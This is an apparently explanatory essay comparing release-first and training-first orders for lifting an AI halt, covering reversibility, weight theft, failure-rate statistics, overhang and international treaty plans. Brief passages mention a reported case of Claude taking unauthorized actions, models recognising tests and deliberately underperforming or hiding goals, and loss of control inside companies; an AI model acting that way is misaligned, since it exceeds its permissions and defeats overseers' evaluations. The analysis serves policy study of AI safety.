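# Lifting an AI Halt in Stages: Release First or Training First

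## What an AI halt stops and the two orders of lifting it

An AI halt is a temporary stop to part of the work of building and distributing frontier models, the most capable AI models. A government can order one, several governments can agree on one by treaty, or a company can impose one on itself. A halt can consist of a training limit, which stops or caps the training of more capable models, a release freeze, which keeps already trained models from outside users, or both. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic took measures that included pausing some training and some releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

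When an AI halt limits both training and release, somebody has to decide which limit to lift first. In the release-first order, companies may release models they have already trained while the training limits stay in force. In the training-first order, companies may train new models but may not release them to outside users until later.

Both orders end in the same place, but the order determines what has built up by the time someone must decide whether to lift the rest of the halt. Several months of release-first produce customers, revenue and a record of how people use and misuse an existing model, while the same months of training-first produce a stronger model that only its developer can use. These results are not equally easy to undo if the decision is to keep the rest of the halt in place.

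### The stages of a model's life

A rule can apply at any of seven stages: pretraining, reinforcement learning, testing, internal use, restricted access, general release and the publication of weights. The stages overlap, and developers go back and forth between them.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Developers feed a model enormous amounts of text, images and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). This produces a base model, which is a file of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model.

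A halt on pretraining stops new base models, but companies can still do a lot with the ones they have. Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, points out that capping the computing power used for training would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve models. Finke (2026) takes such a cap as the working case in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Bengio and colleagues add that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining. A limit on pretraining alone therefore slows progress but doesn't stop it.

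The most important of those later techniques is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. A limit that also covers RL will keep the model's trained skills roughly where they are. The owner can still get more out of the model by giving it more computing time per answer or adding software that lets it plan and use tools. Both happen during inference, the running of a trained model, which a training limit does not cover unless its drafters include it. A developer can also halt RL in part, by pausing the riskier tasks or returning to an earlier saved version of the weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes both.

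Developers often repair a released model by training it further, so a total ban on training would also ban repairs. That would make little sense under the release-first order, where the public is using a model and finding its faults. A workable training limit needs an exemption for safety fixes, and someone has to check that the exemption is used only for them.

Testing comes next, though developers also test throughout training. The company and sometimes outside evaluators run the model on tasks designed to reveal dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, which requires only inference. Halting testing would reduce risk somewhat, because testing involves running the model, but it would also cut off the evidence needed to end the halt.

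Internal use begins when the developer starts using the model for its own work. This is usually called internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines it by task instead. Under that definition, a model counts if it does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, engineering, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not outsiders can use it too. The task-based definition is better for thinking about halts because a company keeps using a model in its own research after it starts selling it. A halt on internal use stops this work and leaves the model file in storage.

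Restricted access extends the model to a vetted group of outside organisations, and general release opens it to almost anyone. Gradual release is meant to allow time between stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a 2023 paper on release methods, describes these gaps as periods for monitoring malicious use and researching harms, and notes that nobody has standardised their length. Whether a halt on general release also covers restricted access depends on its wording. If it doesn't, a company with fifty large customers on its vetted list can keep selling to them. All work before the model reaches customers, from pretraining to internal use, continues.

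Finally, a developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to download. A ban that covers only publication still lets the developer sell access to the model.

### Four states and two routes

Reduce the seven stages to two switches, one for training and one for release, and there are four possible states.

| | Release closed | Release open |
|---|---|---|
| **Training closed** | Full halt. Both orders start here. | Existing models reach the public; no stronger ones are in the making. The release-first order passes through here. |
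| **Training open** | Stronger models are in the making; the public gets none of them. The training-first order passes through here. | No halt. Both orders end here. |

The disagreement is only about the top right and bottom left cells. In practice, the switches also have intermediate positions. Regulators can raise a computing cap in steps, and restricted access is a partial release. A halt can also start outside the top left cell. The agreement that Finke analyses limits training but probably not the use of existing models, so it starts in the top right cell.

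Nothing guarantees that the second step will follow. If a release-first process stalls, it becomes a lasting cap on capability, with a normal market for models below the cap. A stalled training-first process is stranger, because companies keep building stronger models that nobody outside ever gets to use.

### Internal use is a third switch

The table does not show whether a developer is using a model that the public cannot use. A withheld model, meaning a trained model that its developer has not made generally available, counts as "release closed" whether it is sitting in storage or writing most of its developer's code. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, observes that exclusive use by the developer can be a short phase before release or can last for the model's entire life.

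Internal use therefore needs its own limit, and either order may leave it unrestricted. If a halt stops training and release but doesn't cover internal use, the company may use its best withheld model to design experiments, clean data and improve training code in preparation for the day the training limit ends. The effect is more direct in the training-first order, since the newest model can help build the next one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) says that internal deployment "is not parallel to external deployment but upstream of it."

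This switch is hard to turn off. The same paper finds that existing rules blur the boundary between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment", and a company could describe much of its daily work as research. A blanket ban on internal use would also keep the model from the people testing whether it is safe, since the privileged tasks that Charnock and colleagues list include model evaluations and safety research. Lawmakers can at least write rules specifically for internal use. California's SB 53, as Pistillo notes, requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

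### Model A and Model B

Suppose a company finished training Model A in December but has not released it. The company has also planned a stronger successor, Model B. It has code, a dataset and reserved chips for B but has not started training it. B will need three months of pretraining, two of RL and one of testing. A full halt begins in month 1. Regulators lift one part at the start of month 4 and the other at the start of month 10.

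| Month | Release-first order | Training-first order |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A exists. Only staff can use it, and only if internal use is on. | The same. |
| 4 | Vetted organisations get restricted access to A. | B's pretraining begins. A stays inside the company. |
| 5–6 | A goes on general release. B is still a plan. | B's pretraining finishes at the end of month 6. |
| 7–9 | The public goes on using A. B is still a plan. | B goes through RL and then testing. If internal use is on, staff can work with A and with early versions of B. |
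| 10 | The training limit ends and B's pretraining begins. | The release freeze ends. The public gets A and B. |
| 16 | B has finished training and testing, and the public gets it. | The public has had B for six months. |

The public gets A five months sooner under the release-first order than under the training-first order, but gets B six months later. Under the training-first order, only the company has the strongest model in the example from the end of month 6 until month 10.

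Suppose something alarming turns up in month 8. Under the release-first order, the alarm concerns A, and there is nothing to undo for B. Perhaps A helps with some kind of attack that the tests missed. The company can tighten its misuse classifiers, the smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests or outputs. It can also cut access back to the vetted list or withdraw A altogether. Withdrawing A restores the full halt almost exactly, but it can't reverse harm already done, and outsiders may have kept A's answers and trained their own models on them. Bengio and colleagues call this technique distillation. It can't produce a model better than the best existing one, but it spreads that model's abilities.

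Under the training-first order, the alarm in month 8 concerns B. The company can stop the RL run, go back to an earlier version and forbid staff to use any version, and it has no customers to placate. But the model's weights still exist. This is the main point about reversibility that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, makes in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Ending hosted access or internal use ends the risks that come from that use, but ending a training run leaves behind weights that someone could steal, so METR considers training much less reversible.

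A company can delete weights, and if no copy has escaped, deletion removes the danger of theft. But few companies will willingly destroy the product of months of computing, so requiring them to do so is a heavy demand. The likelihood of theft is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, but also report no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. In any case, A's weights can be stolen from month 1 under both orders. The training-first order also exposes B's weights, and if staff have been using B, deleting those weights will not undo what B has already contributed to the company's code and research.

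### Hosted access and published weights

The example assumed that the public reached A through hosted access, meaning that the model runs on machines the developer controls and users send it requests through a website or another program. Hosted access makes release reversible. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that a developer who begins with a small group of hosted users can easily update or retire every running copy. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list the available measures from least to most severe: blocking particular users, capping requests, removing features, prohibiting certain applications, and shutting the model down, if necessary until an independent review approves its return.

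A company may be able to withdraw a model but unwilling to do so. O'Brien and colleagues warn that users come to depend on a model, that a sudden shutdown can break the products they have built on it, and that the developer may lose those users to a competitor. In month 5 the company could withdraw A with little disruption, but by month 9 withdrawing it would interrupt other people's businesses.

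Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call the release of model weights one-directional, because a developer can publish them at any time but nobody can withdraw them afterwards, however willing the developer is. The developer can no longer see what people do with the model. Users can remove its safeguards with a little further training, and a repair reaches only those who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues also stress that outside researchers can study a downloaded model in ways that hosted access does not permit. They observe that running and adapting the largest models takes substantial computing power, which confines the worst misuse to well-resourced groups.

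If the company publishes A's weights in month 5 under the release-first order, a renewed freeze in month 8 can cover only future models. Publishing the weights also weakens the training limit, because anyone with the file and enough chips can then apply RL to A, and regulators must watch all of them instead of a handful of developers. These are close to decisive reasons to allow only hosted release if regulators want to be able to freeze A again.

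### Exit conditions

An exit condition is a stated test that must be met before regulators lift part of a halt. Finke, who calls these relaxation conditions, asks among other things that they track the real level of risk, even when companies are working hard to satisfy the letter of the test, and that everyone can tell when they are met. These two requirements are in tension. A fixed date is clear, but it doesn't measure safety, and developers who expect the limit to expire can spend the waiting time preparing to advance quickly once it does.

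A halt with two or three switches needs a condition for each, and their order determines what evidence is available for the later ones. By month 10 of the release-first order, regulators have evidence from five months of general public use of A. One possible condition for allowing B's training to begin is that this use has caused no incidents. Finke considers a condition of this type and rates the absence of incidents as weak evidence, because safe use of today's models does not establish that stronger ones would be safe. Under the training-first order, the evidence in month 10 is about B itself, the model whose release is in question, but it all comes from tests and the company's own staff.

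## The theoretical case for each order

Regulators who lift a halt in stages act on partial evidence. Public use of Model A and tests of Model B can each seem the obvious way to learn what they need to know, so setting out both arguments helps show which premises matter most.

### The case for releasing first

1. While the training limit holds, nobody builds a model more capable than A.
2. Public use of A delivers its benefits and exposes failures that tests have missed.
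3. If the developer hosts A, it can withdraw the model when a serious failure appears.
4. What people learn from A will help them decide whether B is safe to train.
5. Therefore, regulators should allow A's release before B's training.

Premise 1 is only roughly true, since better software and more computing time per answer can still improve A's results. *The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why the premise still matters a great deal. It considers a regime in which states prohibit training above a computing threshold but let people keep running existing models. Inspectors can find a site large enough to train a frontier model, but the finished model runs on only a few chips, so once a dangerous model exists, they have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

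Deleting the model would not solve the problem either. Ordinary training puts copies on many chips and saves more along the way, and the weights of the top open models take up only about one terabyte. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, because a state that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it to a rival.

All this assumes that A itself is not catastrophically dangerous. Barnett defines that term broadly, to include models that could do great harm directly and models that could substantially help to develop such a model. If A is already good enough at AI research to qualify, the training limit has come too late to serve its main purpose. Even if A is much less capable than that, releasing it gives criminals access to it, along with everyone else.

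### The case for training first

1. Safety researchers learn more about the dangers of advanced AI by studying stronger models.
2. While B stays inside the company, outsiders cannot misuse it.
3. The company can keep B secure and under control while its staff study it.
4. Tests of B bear directly on whether to release B.
5. Therefore, regulators should allow B's training before they allow any release.

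The third premise is the weak one. A company's own staff often work with a less restricted model than its customers do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes "helpful-only" versions, which developers design to comply with any request, and internal systems that can read private code or launch training runs. B could therefore have the fewest restrictions when people know least about it.

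Premise 2 is sounder, but it gives no reason to train B, because keeping models from the public prevents public misuse whether or not anyone trains B. A full halt prevents that misuse equally well, so the reason to train B has to come from premise 1.

### What a clean record proves

The second premise of the release-first case, that use exposes failures, is partly a claim about numbers. Suppose a model fails with the same probability *p* every time anyone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To get a 95% upper bound on *p*, find the value at which so long a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

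(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So *p* is about 3/*n*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the bound to work by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, gives the exact number of clean trials needed to put the rate below 10% (29), 1% (299), and 0.1% (2,995).

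A company that runs 100,000 tests without a failure can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) converts a failure rate into a number of failures by multiplying it by the expected number of queries. Over a billion queries, a rate below 3 in 100,000 could still mean up to 30,000 failures. The true number might be zero, but the company couldn't tell from these tests. To be equally confident of at most one expected failure in a billion queries, it would need to run three billion tests without a failure.

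The best statistical argument for releasing A is that only public use produces so many trials. Ten million clean uses would cut the bound to 300 failures per billion. But nobody checks every conversation with a public model the way testers check every answer. If people notice and report one failure in a hundred, the bound rises to 3/(0.01 × *n*). Ten million apparently clean uses are then no stronger evidence than 100,000 tests with every answer checked. Release without good monitoring therefore exposes the public to risk while giving regulators little evidence.

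Developers can also learn about rare failures from fewer queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, then extrapolates from the riskiest ones to much larger numbers of queries. It suggests drawing the test queries from past use or small beta tests, in the hope that future queries will resemble them. Restricted access to A could supply such queries without general release.

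Skilled attackers can do better still. Kaur describes a hypothetical attack campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed set of prompts, aimed at a harm that occurs once in a thousand tries, would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much. The rates are invented to illustrate the mathematics, but they make it doubtful that releasing a model to millions of ordinary users is the most efficient way to find serious faults.

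### When clean trials mislead

In the 3/*n* rule, *n* is the number of independent trials. Suppose a set of 100,000 tests consists of 1,000 questions, each reworded a hundred times, and the model treats all rewordings of a question alike. The company has effectively run 1,000 trials, so the bound is 3 in 1,000, which allows three million failures in a billion uses.

A model that recognises tests is a more worrying case. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites evidence that models can learn to distinguish testing from deployment, and warns that they may deliberately underperform or conceal their goals. If B behaves well whenever it detects a test, all 100,000 clean results follow from one strategy, and more tests of the same kind add almost no evidence. This problem is worse for the training-first order, because tests supply most of its evidence.

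Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose A complies with 1% of dangerous requests and its misuse classifier misses 1% of dangerous requests. If the two failures are independent, one dangerous request in 10,000 gets through. But wording that gets past the model may also get past the classifier. When nobody knows how the failures are related, the safe assumption under the bound in *R-BED* is that one in 100 gets through.

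After release, every customer uses the same weights, so a single flaw can appear everywhere at once. If a billion uses take a year, 30,000 failures might mean about eighty a day. The same long-run average could also come from several years with few failures, which would look like strong evidence of safety, followed by a hundred thousand failures in a weekend after somebody posts an attack method online.

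That last case involves an adversary, so the failure rate isn't fixed. A fault that random users would hit once in a billion tries will appear on every try for an attacker who knows the right wording. The risk then depends on how hard that wording is to find, and months of requests for recipes and homework help provide little evidence of that.

Regulators might also worry about kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method for bounding the probability of such a failure from the results so far, so that testing can stop once the bound falls below a chosen threshold. It also proves that no useful bound can be set in advance without assumptions about the inputs, because there could always be so many different rare failures that encountering an unseen one remains likely. A rule such as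 "a million clean tests and then release" therefore needs such assumptions to support it.

The argument for learning from use is weakest for catastrophes. Suppose that each use of A has a one-in-a-billion chance of contributing to one. A would then have a 99.99% chance of passing 100,000 tests, so regulators would learn almost nothing about this danger from the results. Yet over a billion uses, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. Public use would eventually reveal the problem, but only through a catastrophe. Kaur concludes that, for sufficiently rare harms, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. That could include evidence that a model lacks the ability to cause the harm.

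So release is a sensible way to learn about failures that are fairly common, visible and recoverable. A later section covers what tests and public use have each found in practice.

### When evidence about Model A applies to Model B

Kaur lists conditions for applying a test result to real use: the sample must be large enough, the test inputs must resemble real ones, and good behaviour must extend beyond the particular inputs in the test. Applying evidence from A to B also requires the two models to be alike in whatever caused A's good or bad results.

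By releasing A, a company learns some things that aren't specific to A, such as how criminals try to open accounts, how quickly staff respond to reports and what ordinary people do with a capable model. Most of this will still be useful when B arrives, as long as the company keeps the same systems and B attracts similar users.

An advantage of training first is that tests of B can help to clear A for release. B is built to be more capable than A, so if experts try hard to get a dangerous ability out of B and fail, A probably lacks it too. However, no amount of experience with A can show that B lacks a new ability. If A can help someone design a cyberattack, B almost certainly can as well, but if A cannot, B still might.

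A model's dispositions, such as whether it is honest or follows instructions under pressure, are harder to predict. Much of A's record should still apply if the company makes B by giving A a little more reinforcement learning, but there is much less reason to expect that if B comes from a new pretraining run with different data.

Even a small doubt about whether A's good record applies to B can outweigh that record. Ten million fully monitored uses without a failure would put A's failure rate below 3 in ten million. Suppose there is a 1% chance that B has a new fault that appears once in a thousand uses. That possibility alone gives B an expected failure rate of 1 in 100,000, over thirty times A's upper bound. Another ten million uses of A would not change B's figure, though a smaller gap between the models might reduce it.

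### Whether safety research needs stronger models

The training-first case depends on the claim that researchers need stronger models to study. The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a version of this claim in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, part of a 2023 online debate among people worried about AI. Astral Codex Ten's summary of the debate, *Pause For Thought*, reports Belrose's view that researchers need advanced models to experiment on when they study alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Before such models existed, Belrose argued, researchers worked from theory, and their theories were often worse than nothing because they continued to confuse the field.

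Daniel Filan replied that the earlier theorists had got some things right and had even described something like the direction modern research took. Others denied that alignment was going as well as Belrose thought. They said a model that has learned to give polite answers might still have different goals, so researchers can learn little from its good behaviour. Supporters of a "surgical pause" accepted that advanced models help research but concluded that development should continue until just before dangerous AI arrives and then stop. Astral Codex Ten notes that nobody may know when that point has come.

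Belrose was arguing against proposals to stop at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. PauseAI (2024), a campaign for a global pause, was still proposing that ceiling a year later. Frontier models are now far stronger, so a training limit today would leave researchers with much better models to study than Belrose feared. Release-first would also let many more people study A, whereas training-first would limit access to B to the company and its guests. The objection now holds only if the most important failures do not appear in any model as weak as A.

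Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, has since given a fuller account in an essay on restraining AI development. Carlsmith supports slowing down when safety requires it and considers alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by the systems themselves, the key use of the time gained. Such work needs capable models and plenty of computing power to run them, and a limit on new training permits both. Carlsmith also wants benign uses of AI to continue during a slowdown, which fits the release-first order, but rejects plans made without considering how development could resume.

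Carlsmith also estimates the harm from delay. People die at a rate of about 0.75% a year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, a year's delay is worthwhile when it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The release-first order delays B by six months, so the required reduction is between 0.05 and 0.5 points. Even that requirement is too strict unless B is the superintelligence, because an ordinary successor would remove only a small part of those risks.

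Carlsmith observes that slowing down becomes more attractive if existing AI makes the world safer during the delay, and less attractive if the world becomes more dangerous. Releasing A could have either effect, since it might help doctors and people who repair software but might also help someone make a biological weapon.

### Hardware overhang

Belrose's other objection, known as the hardware overhang argument, was that chips keep improving while training is paused. When the pause ends, companies can suddenly train with all the computing power that has accumulated, and capability jumps instead of rising gradually. A jump takes away the time that gradual progress gives people to find and fix faults in each model before the next one arrives. Belrose also expected competition from countries outside the pause to create pressure to end it quickly, which would make a gradual exit difficult.

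If overhangs were common, other technologies should provide examples. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, from December 2023, describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress that found none. The closest case was the land speed record. Progress almost stopped between 1939 and 1963 while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Jet-powered cars then broke the record repeatedly within two years, but speeds did not quite reach the old trend line.

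AI Impacts suggests several reasons for this. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. Investors and skilled workers move elsewhere. A halt also reduces demand for the technology's inputs, so they improve more slowly too. The August 2023 post *against argument from overhang risk* makes this last point about AI, arguing that chipmakers have less reason to invest if the largest buyers stop training.

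This last reply works much better against a full halt than against the release-first order. Under release-first, companies sell A to the public and need chips to run it. Commenters on the August 2023 post argued that demand for inference would keep growing if governments paused only the largest training runs. One estimated that companies could train with about 32,000 times as much effective computing power after three years. The estimate is generous, since it assumes three new generations of chips in three years, each four times as fast as the last. But effective computing power would still grow, and another commenter thought that about 90% of the overhang problem would remain.

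The jump would be much smaller for the halt in the example, which stops training for nine months. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, nine months of progress would cut it by a factor of about 2 to 22, before counting any new chips. A limit on training probably slows algorithmic research as well, so the upper end looks unlikely. Regulators could also raise the computing cap in steps, so that no single training run could use everything a company had accumulated.

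Training-first mostly avoids this jump but creates another. In month 10 the public receives A and B together, without having used either. Schools, employers and the people who defend computer networks must adapt to two generations of models at once. Carlsmith also mentions this sort of overhang, in which accumulated progress harms a society that has not adapted to it.

### Which order is safer against which hazard

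The better order depends on what regulators fear most. The table compares what each order adds to the risk before month 10, assuming that the developer hosts A and does not publish its weights.

| Main hazard | Release-first adds | Training-first adds | Safer until month 10 | What could reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | Five months of general access to A | No public access | Training-first | A later release of B that does much more harm than A |
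| Theft of weights | More servers holding A's weights | A second, stronger set of weights | Release-first | A's weights being nearly as dangerous as B's |
| Loss of control | A working for many outside users | B working inside the company, often with fewer restrictions | Release-first | Research on B removing more risk than B creates |

For misuse, the answer can change over a longer period. By the end of month 15, just before B reaches the public under the release-first order, release-first has given the public eleven months of A, while training-first has given it six months of A and B together. If *a* is the average monthly harm from misuse when only A is available, and *b* is the monthly harm when both models are, the totals are 11*a* and 6*b*. Training-first therefore does less harm only if *b* is less than about 1.8 times *a*. Above that ratio, releasing A early and B late is better,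 even though it exposes the public sooner.

That sum assumes that the release freeze ends in month 10. If tests of B alarm the regulators and they keep the freeze, public misuse under training-first stays at zero. The sum also leaves out defence. Defenders could use the months with A to prepare for B, but under training-first a company could give vetted defenders early access to B to repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tool.

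Training-first poses the greater risk from theft if B is much more dangerous than A, because only that order creates B's weights before month 10. Hosting A for the public may spread its weights over more machines, but some extra copies of A would matter less than the addition of B. Withholding B from customers offers no protection once its weights are stolen, because thieves would also bypass any safeguards the company had placed around it.

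Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. A release freeze does little to prevent this, because the system can cause trouble from inside the company. *Pause For Thought* records the fear that a sufficiently powerful model could endanger humanity from a walled-off test environment, before anyone had approved it. Training-first is safer here only if studying B reduces later risk by more than B itself adds. B must be strong enough for researchers to learn something from it that they cannot learn from A, yet weak enough for the company to contain. Such models may exist, but a company planning a large jump in capability has little reason to assume its next model will be one.

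On these grounds, release-first looks better when theft or loss of control is the main concern. If regulators mainly fear misuse and A is already very dangerous, they should keep blocking A's release, but that is no reason to let training resume.

### Alternating small steps

Regulators could also lift both parts of the halt gradually, alternating between them. They could give vetted organisations access to A, allow a little more training, test the result, then widen access to A and allow a little more training again. Similarly, Carlsmith favours restraints that apply again at every new level of capability, with standards that developers can meet, over a single pause followed by a return to the race.

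Several proposals already contain suitable gates. PauseAI wants an international agency to approve large training runs and deployments separately. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, which concerns a single project to build roughly human-level AI, puts checkpoints before pretraining, after pretraining and before internal use. Approval for internal use can be partial, so staff could use B for safety research but not to speed up work on its successor.

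Small steps help most with the transfer problem, because A's record is a better guide to the next model when that model is only slightly stronger. Mistakes should also do less damage, because each new model adds less to what a thief or a rogue system could do. Frequent small increases in the training limit also leave little time for an overhang to develop.

But more gates also mean more chances to get a decision wrong. If ten successive gates each review a different dangerous model, and each has an independent 5% chance of missing the danger, the chance that at least one model gets through is about 40%. Alternation is safer than one big decision only if the next gate can catch an earlier mistake while it is still reversible. Some mistakes will be irreversible because every round of training creates new weights.

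The steps cannot be too slow either if others keep working on AI outside the halt. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years.

The first step should probably be restricted, hosted access to A. It produces evidence quickly without creating new weights, and the company can end it with little disruption while it has few users. A small training step could follow once that access has tested the monitoring and the misuse classifiers, since the next model will depend on both.

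## International plans and how compliance could be checked

A national regulator can demand a company's records and question its staff, but governments have no such power over companies in rival countries. An international halt therefore depends on how well its signatories can detect violations. Two groups have written plans detailed enough to judge by that standard. Both plans put off new training until later but let the public keep using existing models.

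### Plan A and Plan S

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario that the group recommends rather than predicts. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040.

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed some of the scenario's text, explains how the agreement would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locate the existing ones. Most of those are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records help trace the rest. The governments then move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work. The scenario estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips.

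In the scenario, new training then stops worldwide for about six months in 2029 while the governments negotiate what should follow. The public keeps access to existing models throughout.

Under Plan A, training resumes with "total research transparency", which requires companies to publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments, but not their models' weights. From the early 2030s the two governments raise a shared ceiling on capability, companies train up to it, and people everywhere can use the results. Training pauses again in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts, so that these AIs can work on alignment. Plan A is also meant to narrow the gap between companies' internal and public models, as the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes, so none of its stages resembles a long training-first phase.

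The scenario's main rival to Plan A is Plan S, short for "shut it all down". It bans computationally intensive AI research for much longer than six months and also leaves existing models in use. One author told readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement that Plan S was a serious proposal and might be the better one.

The choice depends partly on how long an agreement would last. Alexander notes that nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades, but the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. The authors fear that even a well-run Plan S could collapse within about a decade and restart the race, perhaps in worse conditions. A long wait also helps cheats, and Alexander reports an estimate that a country training in secret on the missing 1.5% of chips would need somewhat more than a decade to reach runaway progress. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms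 keep reducing the hardware a dangerous training run requires.

The choice also depends on whether stronger models help safety researchers, the question that divided Belrose from the critics. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks people who work with AIs on alignment will probably converge on wrong answers. In comments that Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a version of the overhang problem in which chips and banned software techniques pile up under Plan A, and a government or company that broke the agreement could exploit both at once.

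None of these critics wants to withdraw the models people already use. One commenter on the announcement wanted to dissolve the AI companies and outlaw the training of new researchers, but was still content to leave widely deployed models running, reasoning that they probably won't contribute to a loss of human control.

### The draft superintelligence agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also at MIRI, have written a treaty text for something close to Plan S, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs.

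| Size of the run | Training a new model from scratch | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without oversight | Allowed without oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

These caps are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or three times the upper limit. The drafters wanted a margin because algorithms keep improving and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

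Models of any size from before the agreement may stay in use. According to the draft agreement's commentary, 50 to 100 models were above the upper limit as of mid-2025. Many have published weights, and the drafters accept that governments could not stop people from running those. Governments could still prevent large modifications, which is the purpose of the lower cap on further training. That cap is about a thirtieth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, which leaves some room to repair a released model's faults. But it applies to each run separately, so the agreement needs another rule to stop a company from doing several permitted runs in a row.

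To enforce the caps, governments have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters calculate that these chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. At the same speed, they would reach 10^23 in about ten weeks, so a small group could break the cap on modifying existing models much sooner than the cap on building new ones.

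Better algorithms would undermine both caps. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given result, which is at the slow end of Barnett's range. After a little over four years at that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP could achieve what takes 10^24 today, and an unmonitored cluster could finish that run in a week. The draft therefore bans research into better training methods. Under Plan A, such research is instead published, although the governments can forbid companies to use the results.

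The suggested conditions for resuming are demanding:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over years, of solving the field's problems.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and proliferation.
- A globally monitored project is ready to develop AI with caution.

Leaders might also want progress on unemployment and the concentration of power. These conditions relate more closely to safety than a fixed date does, but they fail Finke's requirement that everyone can tell when they are met. In practice, the draft agreement's Executive Council would decide whether experts agree. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and both must approve any lasting change to the thresholds, so the training limit stays if they can't agree.

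All three plans start with existing models already released to the public, so the question of whether to end a release freeze before a training limit never arose. The plans' agreement is weak evidence that release-first is better. It mostly indicates that people who fear superintelligence worry much more about the next model than about the current ones.

No plan of comparable detail seems to let companies train while holding back release for long. The closest is a set of example rules in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about monitoring data centres. Developers would report their models during and after training, but could not deploy one, even internally, until it was on an approved list. A model might have to pass a standard set of tests to be approved. If approvals came slowly, this would amount to lifting the halt on training first,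 with a limit on internal use. The rules are only meant to illustrate what a treaty might require inspectors to check.

### Confirming that a data centre runs only inference

Suppose regulators have allowed Model A's release but kept the training limit, and a data centre's owner claims that its chips only run A. Inspectors from a rival country want proof, but the owner wants to keep A's weights and customers' conversations secret.

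The owner first gives the inspectors separate hashes of A's weights and the software that runs them. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. The inspectors can therefore put A on an approved list without holding a copy of it.

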